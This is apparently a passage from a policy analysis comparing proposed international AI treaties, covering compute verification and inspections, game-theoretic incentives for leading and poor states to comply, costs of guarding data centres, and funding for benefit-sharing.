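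Satellites can identify large data centres, such as one with 10,000 H100 chips, by their size, electrical equipment and heat. A site with that many chips could reach the banned level of training in a little over a day. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are harder to find and could reach it in 12 to 117 days. The superintelligence treaty gives states 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, although one of its appendices allows two years for finding the smallest.

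Inside a declared site, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the work the owner had reported. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop chips secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely. They judged from the models of August 2025 that running existing AI did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They also warned that inspection would be harder under a later treaty.

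The treaty also allows searches of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, but every council member must consent to each search. The United States or China could therefore block a search on its own territory, though each would continue to watch the other through its intelligence services.

Only the council's two members would contribute to the treaty's budget. If the budget were $1 billion a year, for example, each would pay $500 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the more than $300 billion that American companies were likely to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Other parties would get the inspections free, which does little harm as long as the two leading parties want control enough to fund it. But every party would have to find the chips on its territory, move some of them to approved buildings and keep track of its researchers, and the treaty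 gives poorer parties no money for this.

Belfield's checks would begin with a register of advanced chips, which could be started with reports from just six companies. Inspectors could later check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the response. He expects compliance to cost companies a small fraction of what they spend on development. That is plausible for a company training a billion-dollar model, but a poor country's government would have to set up a regulator before the country had any such companies.

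The conditional treaty relies on national institutes, each of which may be able to test models in enough depth only if they were developed in its own country. Other states would then have to accept its results, so a leading state's institute would in effect judge its own country's companies.

### Would a leading state stay?

Most of the treaty models assume that a state gains by leaving the work to others. A race to superintelligence is different if it may also destroy the winner. Suppose that each of two leading states would gain 100 by getting there first and lose 5,000 in a catastrophe. If both have stopped, a state that secretly restarts gains 100 but risks losing 5,000. A government that thinks restarting has more than a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe therefore has a selfish reason to keep to the treaty. At 10 per cent, the figure Scher and colleagues use to argue for a halt,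 it would lose 400 on average by cheating. At 1 per cent, it would gain 50.

Even a worried government may race if it believes the other is racing. It would lose 100 by holding back but would have an even chance of winning by joining in, so it joins in unless doing so raises the danger by more than two percentage points. Inspection helps here mainly by reassuring both sides, since two worried governments that can see inside each other's data centres have little reason to restart. If one of them stops worrying, perhaps after an election, reassurance will not keep it from racing.

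The treaty tries to cover that case by making it harder to leave. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small state might comply. The United States or China would be very unlikely to if it were leaving in order to race, and the threat of the final penalty, an attack on a nuclear power's data centres, is hard to believe. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, which would make the penalty more credible, but the draft doesn't include them.

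Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the United States would give up less because its companies could continue to develop AI. But the main penalty, a loss of chips, has little force against the United States, whose companies design most of them, unless the other suppliers (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) act together. At many steps in production, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, so a supplier that broke away to sell to everybody could lose the parts or machines it needs from the rest. This mutual dependence makes a small group of suppliers more stable than the ten identical states in Barrett's model.

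The conditional treaty would be easy for a leader to join but hard to keep. The leader would pay only for audits until the institutes ordered a pause, and would then have to stop just when its newest model looked most valuable. If audits cost 1 a year and a pause costs 100, the other parties can infer little from years of compliance about whether the leader would obey an order to pause.

The middle-power partnership excludes both leaders, so the question is whether its own strongest members would stay. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. Ten members splitting that equally would pay about $2.1 billion each, and if one left, the other nine would pay about $2.3 billion each. A member could therefore leave without ending the project and try to buy access to the finished model later. The others can discourage this by charging outsiders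 more, which would make the partnership a club. If they published the model's weights instead, every outsider could free-ride.

### Would a poor host of data centres stay?

Under the superintelligence treaty, a poor state that stays out can expect its suppliers to refuse it AI chips. It also needs permission to buy other advanced chips, which the treaty defines broadly enough to include those in many everyday products. These restrictions give the state a strong reason to join, but a weaker reason to guard a data centre well, which costs money every year after it joins. Outsiders could also reduce the effect of the restrictions by renting chips in members' data centres, unless the members blocked this too.

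A poor state that needs only a few chips would lose nothing by staying out of Belfield's agreement, since the newest AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A state that earns money from large data centres would lose more. Belfield compares a host with lax rules to a tax haven and expects suppliers to cut it off. Its existing chips would keep working but would soon be outdated. Suppliers could start selling again once it complied, so a state that had merely been slow to build up its controls would not lose its industry permanently.

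The conditional treaty's threshold applies to development, so a host whose data centre only runs finished models may have no duties under it, even though a thief could copy the weights there. The middle-power partnership aims to keep as little of its compute as possible in non-member states. A poor host would need to join, but it may have little money and few AI researchers to offer, only cheap land and electricity.

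### A data centre the host cannot afford to guard

This example uses illustrative figures to show what these terms could mean for a low-income state. The treaty's members offer the state a supervised data centre that would be worth $70 million a year to it. Guarding the centre to the required standard costs $50 million a year, but the state can spare only $10 million. At that level of spending, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody steals model weights or uses the chips for forbidden training, which would cost the other members $1 billion. Spending the full $50 million cuts the chance to 1 per cent.

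The state could instead use chips in a well-guarded centre abroad. It would split the cost of $20 million a year equally with the members. This option is worth $50 million to the state, less than a centre at home, because it brings fewer jobs and another government could cut off the state's access.

| Outcome | Host's net gain ($ million a year) | Other members' expected cost ($ million a year) |
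|---|---|---|
| No aid, weak guarding goes unnoticed | 60 | 100 |
| No aid, inspectors close the centre | −10 | 0 |
| Aid of $40 million | 60 | 50 |
| Exclusion, no other supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusion, a rival supplies the chips | 60 | 100 |
| Use of a guarded centre abroad | 40 | 10 |

Without aid, the state cannot meet the standard, even though the centre is worth more to it than full protection costs. It gains more by signing and guarding the site badly than by staying out, unless inspectors are at least 86 per cent likely to close the site. Permanent inspectors, as in the superintelligence treaty, might make closure that likely. The state would then expect closure and stay out, so the treaty would exclude it even though nobody had decided to.

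Aid halves the members' cost compared with weak guarding, but some members have to pay for it. If ten members share the harm equally, aid saves each $9 million a year, so none would pay the $40 million alone. Five of them could pay $8 million each and still gain, so each member has a reason to hope that five others will pay. If two large members each bear 30 per cent of the harm, aid saves each of them $27 million for a payment of $20 million, and neither can rely on the other to pay the full $40 million. A two-member council is therefore a promising source of aid, although Scher and colleagues do not give their council that task.

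The members lose nothing by excluding the state if it has no other supplier. If the chance that a rival steps in is above 50 per cent, they lose less by giving aid than by excluding the state. They lose less by offering the use of a centre abroad once that chance passes 10 per cent. The members also lose least by this offer among the ways to include the state, but the state prefers a centre of its own and can use the rival's offer to bargain for one.

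The superintelligence treaty already allows a version of this remote use, since owners of small clusters could move their chips to a larger monitored site and keep using them from home.

### Who would pay for benefit-sharing

Benefit-sharing means giving states without advanced AI some of the gains from it, through money, training, computing power or access to models. Belfield would make it one of his agency's main tasks, just as promoting civilian nuclear energy is one of the IAEA's. The agency would help states build skills and computing infrastructure and support joint projects for the public good. Scher and colleagues suggest pooling resources early in negotiations, so that states could use AI without paying for their own programmes.

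Most of the funding ideas are voluntary. Belfield reports that a French national commission recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a voluntary fund, with a target of up to $3 billion, to build AI skills, data and computing power in poorer countries.

The UN fund is not meant to pay for guards, but if it reached its target and spent everything on them, it could give 15 data centres the $40 million a year used in the example for five years. A fund that pays for computers without also paying for their protection could add weak links. Voluntary contributions are also an unreliable way to pay guards, as the IAEA's experience with its Nuclear Security Fund suggests.

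### Objections and replies

Critics of a halt can object that it handicaps whoever is ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they reply that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that their treaty would stop China too. This reply is only partly convincing, because every other state could train up to the permitted limit while the leading states stood still. The leading states could keep using their existing models, but the gap would narrow, and a government will accept that only if it takes the danger seriously. Belfield instead expects the agency to begin among American allies, so that they are not held back by rules China ignores, but this leaves the strongest competitor outside.

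Another objection is that sharing the benefits also spreads dangerous capability. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty said the same about civilian nuclear help. The designs can partly meet this objection, because a state can share the use of AI without sharing the means to build it. Belfield suggests that states unable to buy ordinary chips could import ones with slow chip-to-chip connections. A hospital could run a finished model on these chips, but it would be hard to join them into a cluster for training a leading one. People could still misuse a finished model, for example to plan cyberattacks. Providing access through a supervised service is safer than handing over the model's weights, because the supplier can refuse requests and close accounts. The safest forms of sharing therefore leave the recipient most dependent on the supplier, and Abecassis and colleagues warn middle powers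 against such dependence.

Export penalties may also drive states outside the treaty to build their own chip supply. Belfield accepts this but replies that existing American controls already create the same incentive, and that an independent supply chain would take years, if not decades, to build. He was writing in 2024, and a year later Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging industry was already producing some notable AI chips. The incentive to build also depends on how long the penalty is expected to last. Suppose that a chip industry costs $60 billion to build and that exclusion costs a state $10 billion a year. A state that expects to be readmitted in five years will wait, while one that expects exclusion to last ten years or more will build. Belfield's offer to resume sales to states that comply therefore weakens the motive to build, as well as softening the penalty. Few poor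 states could raise $60 billion, so the penalty works best against them, but they are also the least likely to build dangerous AI.

The last objection is that two powers would decide for everyone. Under the superintelligence treaty, the United States and China can together amend the text for all parties. Other states may attend a review conference every three years and send recommendations, which the council may ignore. A state that dislikes a change can leave only by giving up its large clusters. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly, reflects where AI development takes place and could admit more members. But a state that expects the rules to change without its consent has less reason to join and more reason to hide chips beforehand. The ozone treaty's fund gives recipients half the seats, so donors share control over the money but keep their veto. A similar arrangement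 would give other states a say over aid and inspection costs and leave the two powers in charge of the training limits.

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to gain a voice by building leading models, which they describe as valuable cards in future negotiations. This conflicts with the halt, because a frontier model would take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Middle powers could offer to give up the project in return for seats on the council, but only if Washington and Beijing believed the middle powers could complete it. A serious attempt would add another competitor to the race and another set of model weights to guard. It would also do little for the poorest states, which have no seat on the council and too few chips and researchers to credibly threaten to build a leading model.
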